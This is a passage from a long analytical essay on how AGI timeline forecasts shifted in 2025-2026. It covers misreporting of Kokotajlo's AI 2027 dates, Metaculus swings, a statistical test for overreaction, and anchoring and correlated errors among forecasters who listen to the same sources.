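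A journalist could use genuine quotations from Hassabis to report that his AGI date is getting closer, receding or holding steady, depending on which interviews are compared. Using the midpoints of his forecasts, the slope from February to October 2026 is about −5, meaning his date moved earlier at a rate of about five years per year. From January 2025 to June 2026 the slope is exactly 1, meaning his date receded as fast as time passed. From January 2025 to October 2026 it is about 0.1, as steady as Legg's.

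The midpoints make his remarks look more exact than they were. "Probably" three to five years is a stronger claim than a 50% chance in five to ten, and he may not have been choosing his words with earlier interviews in mind. During the same week in India, he also said "maybe within the next five years", according to Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026). Business Today paraphrased five to eight years as "by the end of the decade", although five years from then was already 2031. His oldest and vaguest estimate is from May 2023, when he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*).

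Unlike Kokotajlo, Hassabis hasn't published a list of reasons for his latest change. 澎湃新闻 suggests it was partly because of progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, but its evidence is mainly the company's fundraising and trial plans. Hunt calls the technical reason an open question, which seems fairer.

### Did Amodei's date slip?

Dario Amodei's record has caused a more basic argument about whether two of his forecasts describe the same capability. In August 2023, Patel asked him when AI would be roughly at human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but he thought a model that seemed like "a generally well educated human" even after an hour of conversation could arrive in two or three years. In a February 2025 statement, he wrote that AI would "possibly" amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

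Critics say Amodei's date is always two to three years away, and compare it with Musk's promises about self-driving cars. Amodei's defenders reply that his later date is for a harder milestone, since doing original scientific research is much harder than talking like an educated person for an hour. The critics answer that "well educated" and "highly intelligent" sound much the same, and that Amodei has never explained the difference.

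Even if the milestone is the same, the slope depends on which statement from early 2025 one uses. The midpoint of the 2023 range is early 2026. The February statement points to about the start of 2027, so the predicted date slipped roughly 0.9 years over 1.5 years, a slope of 0.6. Kanchwala also mentions remarks from Davos in January 2025 in which Amodei reportedly said two to three years. Using those remarks instead gives a slope of 1.

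Amodei's defenders have the better case on the wording. He began his 2023 answer by separating thresholds, and he chose one about how a model comes across in conversation. If that was his milestone, he may well have been right, since the deadline was August 2026 and many people would say chatbots had met the description by then. But he was answering a question about human-level AI, so listeners could easily have remembered "two or three years" as his date for that. There would be no dispute if he had given a date for each threshold. At least one of his defenders also thinks he has probably been too optimistic in general.

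### How two and a half years became seven

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. At the end of that year, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released a new forecasting model and a website where readers could adjust its assumptions. In January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. He had delayed it by about two and a half years since *AI 2027*, but Inc reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034.

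In its correction, the AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three types and named the outlets that made each one.

| Outlet | Implied that the authors were confident about 2027 | Compared the old modal year with a different statistic | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Independent* | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | – | – |
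| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Washington Post* | – | Yes | Yes |

Inc makes the first error in its most extreme form, opening with the claim that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The scenario has two endings, and AI kills almost everyone in only one of them, in 2030. The *Guardian* story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, calls *AI 2027* a scenario but then compares the new forecast with what Kokotajlo "initially predicted".

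In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the scenario uses 2027. That year was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Rewriting the whole scenario for 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so they kept 2027.

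The second error is comparing a modal year with another kind of estimate, such as a median. A reporter who wrote down the invented forecaster's modal year, 2028, and later heard the median, 2033, would announce a five-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

Most of the outlets compared the old modal year with another figure, the model's output when every assumption is set to its median value. This output often differs from the median forecast. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years, regardless of the other. The median for each stage is two years, so setting both to their medians gives a total of four. But of the nine equally likely combinations, five take seven years or more, so the median for the whole project is seven. Forecasters find the median of a model like this by running it many times with different values and taking the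 middle result.

The *Washington Post* also compared the old modal year with new medians, though these were Kokotajlo's own estimates, which he had posted on social media.

The third error, made by four of the five outlets, was to attribute Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The website opened with Lifland's settings, and his timelines were about four years longer than Kokotajlo's. A note in the top left corner explained this.

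About one year of the seven-year delay comes from starting at the modal year of 2027 instead of Kokotajlo's median of 2028. The real change in his median, from 2028 to December 2030, accounts for about two and a half years. The remaining three and a half years, roughly, seem to come from using Lifland's settings and from measuring to superintelligence rather than AGI, which comes earlier in the model.

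The authors accepted part of the blame. They wrote that comparing the old modal year with a new median was wrong, "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very ...". They published both, with the history of their medians, changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings, and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. They also noted that people other than journalists had been confused. The year in the title probably added to the confusion.

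TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), published on 7 January, gave the new date as 2030, while some other outlets reported 2034. The 2030 date matches Kokotajlo's median, but his median was for AGI and the headline is about superintelligence.

### Still 2034 in October

The wrong number kept spreading after the correction. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median that month was actually December 2030. The article later contradicts itself by giving 2034 as his date for superintelligence.

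By October the story was also out of date. In April, and again since then, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to an earlier date, and his median for AGI was less than three years away. Voss presents him as one of several experts who had become more doubtful that AGI would arrive soon, but he had become less doubtful over the previous nine months. The article shows that the figure was still circulating, but not how many people saw or believed it.

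### Two famous old quotations

Misreported timelines can last much longer than nine months. Herbert Simon did make his well-known twenty-year prediction, first in 1960. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon was describing what would be technically possible. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. It is not clear that he was predicting AGI in the modern sense.

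Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may never have said the line he is often mocked for. In a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw the article and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said the quotation was "made up".

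There are good reasons to doubt Darrach's reporting. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach. Darrach nevertheless described it hurrying from office to office. He also misspelled its name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Peter Hart, another team member, wrote more gently in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

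Minsky may still have said what *Life* quoted. He was certainly an optimist, and in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But if a generation is 25 years, that meant about 1992, so the *Life* quotation would mean that he had brought the date forward by about sixteen years in the space of three years. Minsky later said he had agreed with a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he had been.

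The online archive Boys Who Cried AI lists the quotation among its failed forecasts, with a predicted arrival date of 1978. The entry cites the *Life* interview and explains that the AI methods of the time did not scale as expected, but it leaves out Minsky's denial.

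## Do forecasts follow evidence or hype?

Many other forecasters changed direction, as Hassabis and Kokotajlo did. During 2025 and 2026, most people who forecast AGI moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again. News about AI justified some of this. The rest may have been a hype cycle, in which expectations swing more than the change in evidence justifies.

### Two years of changing dates

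The first swing began in late 2024, when OpenAI unveiled o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They could solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier models could not. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on Metaculus put the date at July 2031 on the harder of the site's two AGI questions.

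In the second half of the year, expectations of rapid AI progress weakened, and Rob Wiblin tried to explain why in an episode recorded on 29 January 2026. Companies had trained the new models on problems with checkable answers, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. It mostly didn't, and models that had become much better at mathematics still couldn't book a flight on their own. Much of the improvement had also come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Companies could afford to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to increase it from one minute to a hundred. By then the Metaculus date was November 2033.

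Podcast guests were saying similar things. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI at Tesla, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of AI agents, and that talk of a "year of agents" was over-prediction. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said existing agents couldn't fill that role because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years instead of one or fifty. Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

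Fortune (2025) quotes a chief executive who wrote that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy was surprised that people found ten years gloomy, and replied that it should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". His estimate disappointed only people who had expected AGI sooner. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, which also sounded cautious even though the range began in 2030.

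Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December programmers, including Karpathy, began to report that agents could finish sizeable projects on their own. Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's February verdict that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

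Karpathy had changed his mind about coding, but he didn't give a new date for AGI. He told people with important code to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them. An agent like that could be very useful to a programmer and still fall well short of the employee he had described in October.

Wiblin's explanation of the long timelines was out of date almost as soon as he recorded it. 80,000 Hours published the written version with an update saying that the mood had reversed. In July, Wiblin called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". The shift has continued. In late 2026, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a forecast date of 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

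| Time of forecast | Metaculus date for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The forecast date first moved 28 months later over about 13 months, then 43 months earlier over about ten. Both changes are large, but if the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the date moves a year later every year, so about 13 months of the first change would have happened without any news. Bad news or a more pessimistic mood has to account for the other 15.

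The forecasts were also very spread out to begin with. Earlier, when the Metaculus date was also April 2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A shift of two or three years in the median is fairly modest compared with a range of more than eleven years.

### A steadier line underneath

Epoch AI combines the results of about 40 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index did not rise more slowly in the second half of 2025, which suggests that AI progress had not slowed. Wiblin describes roughly constant progress from 2022 to 2024, then progress two to three times as fast from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In his January account, the pace doubled in April 2024, so the size and timing of the speed-up depend on how one fits the trend. In both accounts, the faster trend continued through late 2025, and GPT-5 was in line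 with it, although much of the public considered the model a flop.

Forecasts do not seem to simply follow capabilities. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace of progress would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Each further month of fast progress should have made the new trend more believable and moved AGI forecasts earlier, but the date on Metaculus moved later.

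But a pessimist could accept every point on Epoch's graph and still have reason to expect progress to slow in 2026. In January, Wiblin thought that more than two thirds of the gains from reasoning models had come from extra thinking time. If so, companies had already used most of the available increase in thinking time, and they couldn't repeat it until someone made many more chips.

The data behind that argument turned out to be weak. Part of it was researcher Toby Ord's estimate that training models to reason might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training did. According to the update to Wiblin's piece, that estimate rested on thin evidence from older models. Redwood Research later found that, on METR's software tasks, AI's costs had stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin partly withdrew the point in July. So some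 of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 came from reasons that people could state and check rather than from a mood, although those reasons were partly wrong. A gloomy mood may still have made a weak argument easier to accept.

A steady index can also hide sudden changes in usefulness. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row to finish a task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes about 13% of its tasks. Halving the error rate to 1% per step raises that to about 37%, and halving it again to 0.5% raises it to about 61%.

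Wiblin suspects that something like this happened in December 2025. He saw no progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), which sceptics had said agents would need. He thinks the models had instead become less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a job was quicker than doing it oneself. Karpathy could therefore have been right to be unimpressed in October and impressed in December, even with nothing unusual on the graph.

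### Everyone turns at once

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks fifteen forecasts, including those of Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, at four points between 2023 and April 2026. The milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

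The tracker is less precise than it looks. FutureSearch admits that applying its definition to some of these people is "a bit of a stretch", and it rounds the dates of their statements. A revision from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025", which matters because opinion was reversing around then. The fifteen opinions are also not independent, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together and most of the others probably read one another's work.

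Well-informed people who see the same startling result should all revise their forecasts in the same direction, so unanimity alone isn't evidence of hype. FutureSearch's closing remark is more worrying, because the writer admits to having a fair idea of which direction the next update will take. Forecasters who handle evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict this, since someone who expects to be persuaded next month has reason to change their mind now.

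### A test for moving too much

The same principle leads to a way of checking whether a forecaster changes their mind more than they should. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, need only a probability recorded at several times, such as someone's chance of AGI by the end of 2030. They add up the squares of the changes:

movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …

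One measure of uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds by large amounts should therefore, on average, be learning a lot and ending up much surer.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses remove.

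The general proof is short. When a forecaster moves from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out to

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

A rational forecaster's expected next probability is the current one, so *p* − *p*′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

A forecaster might raise their probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 45%, lower it to 30%, then raise it to 45% again. Each change is 0.15, so the movement is 3 × 0.15² = 0.0675. Their uncertainty rises by 0.0375, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It should have fallen by as much as the movement, so the excess is 0.0675 + 0.0375 = 0.105.

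A rational person could easily look that bad after an unlucky run of news, because the rule is about averages. A simple version of the test rejects rationality at the usual 5% level only if the movement in one series exceeds twenty times the initial uncertainty. For someone who starts at 30%, that threshold is 4.2, or about 187 swings of 15 points. Augenblick and Rabin have sharper methods, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold for a forecaster who starts at 50% is about a quarter as high, which would still require dozens of swings.

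The remedy is to pool many forecasters' records. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 44 forecasters with records like the one above. Those records would also have to be reasonably independent. If fifteen people all react to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, their records are closer to one independent record than to fifteen.

A list of AGI dates isn't enough to test whether a forecaster is following evidence or hype, because it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster was. Moving from 2031 to 2033 and back is a large change for someone who was sure to within a year, but a small one for someone whose realistic range covers decades. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be the likely result of rational learning under some circumstances.

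If we assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, we can convert the Metaculus dates into rough probabilities. The implied chance of AGI by July 2031 was 50% at the start of 2025, about 38% in January 2026 and about 61% in late 2026. The movement is 0.067, which exceeds the 0.012 fall in uncertainty by 0.055. This excess points towards overreaction, but it is far too small to rule out a perfectly rational crowd. The three snapshots also miss any movement between them.

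There is better evidence about forecasters in general. Augenblick and Rabin tested whether people's forecasts moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. They studied more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement. Some people moved too much on one question after another, so the tendency seems to be a personal trait. Prices on Betfair, a large sports betting exchange, showed almost no excess movement once the researchers had removed very brief fluctuations. People who forecast AGI may well share the bias of the geopolitical forecasters, since they are individuals who get little feedback, but nobody seems to have run the test on them.

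In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In AI, most weeks bring weak evidence, such as an impressive demo or a gloomy interview, and strong evidence is rare. If AI forecasters react the same way, their forecasts could swing too much from month to month and still be too slow to reflect a lasting change in the pace of progress.

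### Real surprises

Much of what happened in this period would have moved a careful forecaster too. Few people knew in advance whether training on mathematics would make models good at everything, and the answer was bad news for short timelines. The arrival of useful agents was good news for them. In July Wiblin went through eight developments from 2026 and asked of each whether he had expected it. Five made him think AGI would come sooner:

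- useful agents, which had arrived about a year early
- the growth in AI companies' revenue
- Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research
- a jump in ability from Anthropic's very large Mythos model
- the lower cost of thinking time.

AI's continued trouble with running a business suggested a later date, and the geometry result from May was ambiguous. The eighth development was that METR's measure of task length was still doubling every four months. Wiblin was impressed, but he had already expected that trend to continue, so it gave him no reason to change his date. Many people who cite METR's graph as a reason for shorter timelines don't consider whether they had already expected the trend. Overall, Wiblin moved his timeline about one year earlier, which he thought was typical of the people he reads.

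Revenue is useful evidence because it is harder to explain by mood. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and about $65 billion by September, according to Todd. Even *AI 2027* had projected only $38 billion for the leading company by then. The rental price of a 2022 chip, which would normally fall every year, rose by half in the months after AI agents became popular. Customers can believe hype too, but those who pay by the hour have a strong incentive to notice when a tool is useless.

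Forecasts of test results were also too cautious. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. If excitement had inflated these forecasts, they should have been too high. AGI dates could still be too early, since an AI that excels at mathematics may be poor at other work, but the people giving those dates weren't exaggerating how much AI would improve over the next year.

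In its February update, 80,000 Hours said that the calm of October 2025 had probably gone too far, and that the new urgency was probably going too far as well. The first judgement has held up better than the second, because by late 2026 the Metaculus date was earlier than it had been before the calm set in. But the current date could be the peak of another cycle, which would make it a poor standard for judging the earlier cycles.

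### The November 2026 shift

The latest shift in forecasts shows how hard it is to separate evidence from hype while the shift is still happening. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly and that it felt "somewhat more confident" in them. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

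In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

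A result with less than a one-in-25 chance should change a forecast considerably, and this one also casts doubt on an earlier revision. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. A major reason was that the team had come to expect less help from AI in research before that point. The November surprise concerned this kind of help, so some of the long timelines of 2025 seem to have come from a modelling choice that now looks mistaken.

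Still, much depends on METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end most of the shock would disappear. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source, and warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their post soon appeared among the factors listed beside the Metaculus question. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, many forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

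Some people who follow AI closely still disagreed after METR published its estimate. When Kokotajlo and Erdil spoke to Patel later that month, they differed on how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029.

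## Do listeners and forecasters anchor on interviews?

Forecasters who revise their timelines together may be reacting to the same evidence, but they also listen to many of the same interviews. Suppose someone who expects AGI in 2040 hears Demis Hassabis say it is two to three years away, then changes their date to 2035. The number itself may have pulled their estimate down, which is anchoring and would have happened even if the number had been chosen at random. They may instead have deferred to Hassabis because they trust him, in which case the same words from a stranger would have had little effect. Or they may have learnt something new, such as a result Hassabis described. In that case, they should move just as far if an anonymous engineer describes it, and not at all if they had already read about it.

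Deferring to insiders can be reasonable. Most people defer to their doctors, and someone with no time to study AI has to get a timeline from somewhere. Whether people shift their forecasts towards the dates they hear is a separate question from how much they should trust insiders.

### A number from a wheel

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, figures that *Anchoring and Adjustment* repeats. The 55-point gap between two irrelevant numbers therefore produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, about 36%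 as large.

If anchoring affected AI dates the same way, a host who asked "before or after 2030?" would get answers about seven years earlier than one who asked "before or after 2050?" The effect is probably smaller for professional forecasters. Few people know how many UN members are African, whereas a forecaster with a written model can rely on that instead. People in the experiment also had to compare the wheel's number with the answer, which a listener who hears a date in passing doesn't have to do. But hosts sometimes set up the comparison, as Dwarkesh Patel did when he told his guests that extreme superintelligence could come soon and then asked for their views.

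Tversky and Kahneman could call the effect an error because a wheel spin contains no information about the UN. But a date from someone who runs an AI laboratory may well contain some information about AI. If a listener moves 36% of the way towards that date, the size of the move doesn't show whether the listener is biased or sensible.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Later experiments replaced the wheel with other people's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles without talking, answered each question five times, and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, they saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's average for two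 others, and everyone's earlier answers for the remaining two.

When students saw other people's answers, their own estimates moved closer together, but their combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. Their confidence still rose more than it did on questions they answered alone. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain this. When errors are squared,

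average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, and three forecasters start out with 2028, 2034 and 2046. Their average is 2036, which is four years late, so the group's squared error is 16. The spread (the average squared distance from 2036) is 56, and the average individual squared error is 72. After comparing forecasts, they settle on 2035, 2036 and 2037. The group's squared error is still 16, but the spread is now less than 1, so the average individual squared error has fallen to about 17.

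Listening to one another has made the forecasters much more accurate on average, but an official who consults all three has gained nothing because their average forecast hasn't changed. The official is worse off in one way, since the forecasts now cover only three years and exclude 2032.

### When influence helps a group

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether it matters who influences whom. Lerner (2017), in *Penn Study*, describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people guessed things like the number of calories in a plate of food. They had three tries and could earn up to $10 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while the rest joined 40-person networks and could see their contacts' guesses before revising their own. In one network design everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other one person was connected to everyone.

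The networks with equal influence became more accurate, but the people working alone did not. This is probably because people with good first guesses changed them less, so the average moved toward them. In the networks with a central person, the result depended heavily on whether that person was right. Damon Centola, one of the researchers, said such leaders made their groups worse more often than better. Becker later tried equal networks on financial forecasts, which are closer to AI timelines than calorie estimates are. Individuals became more accurate there too, but the groups' averages didn't noticeably improve.

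Podcasts resemble the network with a leader, since Hassabis reaches a huge audience but hears from almost none of them. Such concentrated influence doesn't always hurt the audience's collective accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first guesses included a few wildly high ones, because it kept them from dragging up the average. When the first guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better.

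A simple weighted average can model a leader's effect on a group's forecast. If the group's average date for AGI is 2040, the leader says 2028 and the leader has a weight of one third, the group's average moves to 2036. The new average is more accurate if AGI arrives before 2038, the midpoint between 2036 and 2040, and less accurate if it arrives later.

AGI forecasts are skewed, with some people saying 2030 and others 2150, and this kind of skew favours groups with a leader. But in the model of Almaatouq and colleagues, the leader is a random member of the group. Podcast hosts don't choose guests at random, and people with surprising dates make good guests. Expert panels such as LEAP also report medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, so a leader would have less error to correct.

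### Whom AI forecasters listen to

There is much less direct evidence about AI forecasts. The best-known attempt to collect some began with Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Clarke complained that people there liked to share their AI timelines but rarely said where they got them. He suspected that they were treating each other's timelines as independent opinions when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

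Clarke then surveyed users of that forum and the related forum LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. In October 2022, 91 people answered. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent view, each given at least twice as often as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early writer on AI risk) and Holden Karnofsky (who worked with Cotra at the funder Open Philanthropy). The order was similar when first choices earned three points, second choices two and third choices one.

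So deference was common in this group, but the survey doesn't show that interviews caused it. None of the five most frequently named people ran an AI company, and Cotra was best known for a long written report. The survey also took place a month before ChatGPT came out, when reporters had less reason to ask company heads about AGI.

Anyone could respond, so the 91 people may not represent the forums, let alone everyone who thinks about AI timelines. People who had worked out their own view may have been keener to answer, and some may have exaggerated their independence. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view when it came largely from spending time with a particular group. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each name, so someone who moved a year towards Cotra's date looks the same as someone who adopted it outright.

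People can find it hard to tell whether they are learning from a speaker or deferring to one. In a comment on Clarke's post, a reader called Emrik pointed out that when someone smart says AI is *N* years away for certain technical reasons, a listener may think the reasons were convincing when they mainly served as an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also probably left out the arguments on the other side.

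Another reader, Evan Gaensbauer, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some new level of ability. Hardly any of them could explain why, except that smart people they trusted were saying so. When he asked further, he found that some of those people had heard it from Hassabis. This is the closest thing to a documented case of an executive's forecast spreading from person to person, though it rests on one man's memory four years later. Gaensbauer had forgotten what the ability was, but he remembered that it arrived about a year afterwards, so deferring to Hassabis had worked in this case.

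### What forecasters say moved them

A few forecasters have recorded why they changed their dates. In his history for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland wrote of his 2024 move towards earlier dates, "I forget why I updated," but suggested that spending time around people with shorter timelines had played a part. Three years earlier, he had deliberately discounted such people's views, reasoning that those who go into AI safety tend to have short timelines to begin with.

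Kokotajlo's August 2025 entry mentions a good conversation about timelines with Ryan Greenblatt the day before. A year later, he estimated how quickly AI's contribution to coding speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it doubled about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, who thought growth was slower. In the simplest version of his forecast, AI has to go from making programmers twice as fast to making them 20 times as fast, and the slower rate adds about six months.

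All of this influence came from colleagues and acquaintances. The clearest case involving AI companies is the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, in which Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder earlier. The last reason listed is that some company researchers the team respects still expected automated AI research sooner than the team did, and had become more insistent about it. According to a footnote, if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of some that they can must count slightly in favour.

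The team says it gave these claims little weight because many other researchers expect AI to take longer. It doesn't say how much of the change the claims caused. The researchers who made them had also spoken to the team in private, so even this case can't isolate the effect of public remarks.

Claims that interviews have a larger effect tend to come without data. Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* quotes a *Forbes* column by Rob Toews, who wrote that Andrej Karpathy's and Ilya Sutskever's 2025 interviews with Patel "both reflected and shaped" the wider community's views. It is easy to believe that the interviews reflected those views, but Toews offers nothing to support the claim that they shaped them. If the interviews reflected a change already under way, it is harder to show that they caused any of it.

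### What fifty opinions are worth

Clarke's worry about the same ten people has a simple mathematical form. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error says nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error. When a single forecast has variance σ², the average of all *n* has a variance of

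σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

For independent forecasters the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With 50 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50 ÷ 25.5, or slightly less than two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 50 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
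|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a group of any size gives no more information than 1/*r* independent forecasters. Nobody knows *r* for AGI dates, because measuring it would take many questions with known answers and AGI can arrive only once. Errors can also be highly correlated without copying, since forecasters who all rely on METR's measurements will share any error in them, even if they never listen to one another.

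How informative a group's average forecast is depends on how many members copy the same source. If 50 people copy ten independent experts, with five people following each, their average is as informative as ten independent forecasts. If 25 of them copy one expert and the other 25 work out their own dates, it is as informative as fewer than four, because that expert's error gets half the weight. Counting the expert once would leave 26 independent forecasts. This is a good reason for people to say "I'm using Cotra's date" instead of just "2040", as Clarke asked them to.

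People who don't know they share a source can also become far too confident. A comment on Clarke's post describes a rule for combining probabilities. If two people start from even odds, see completely separate evidence and each arrive at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, they should multiply their odds when they meet. That gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. A third person who also reached 70% from separate evidence would bring them to 93%. But if all three got their 70% from the same podcast episode, they should still be at 70% after they talk.

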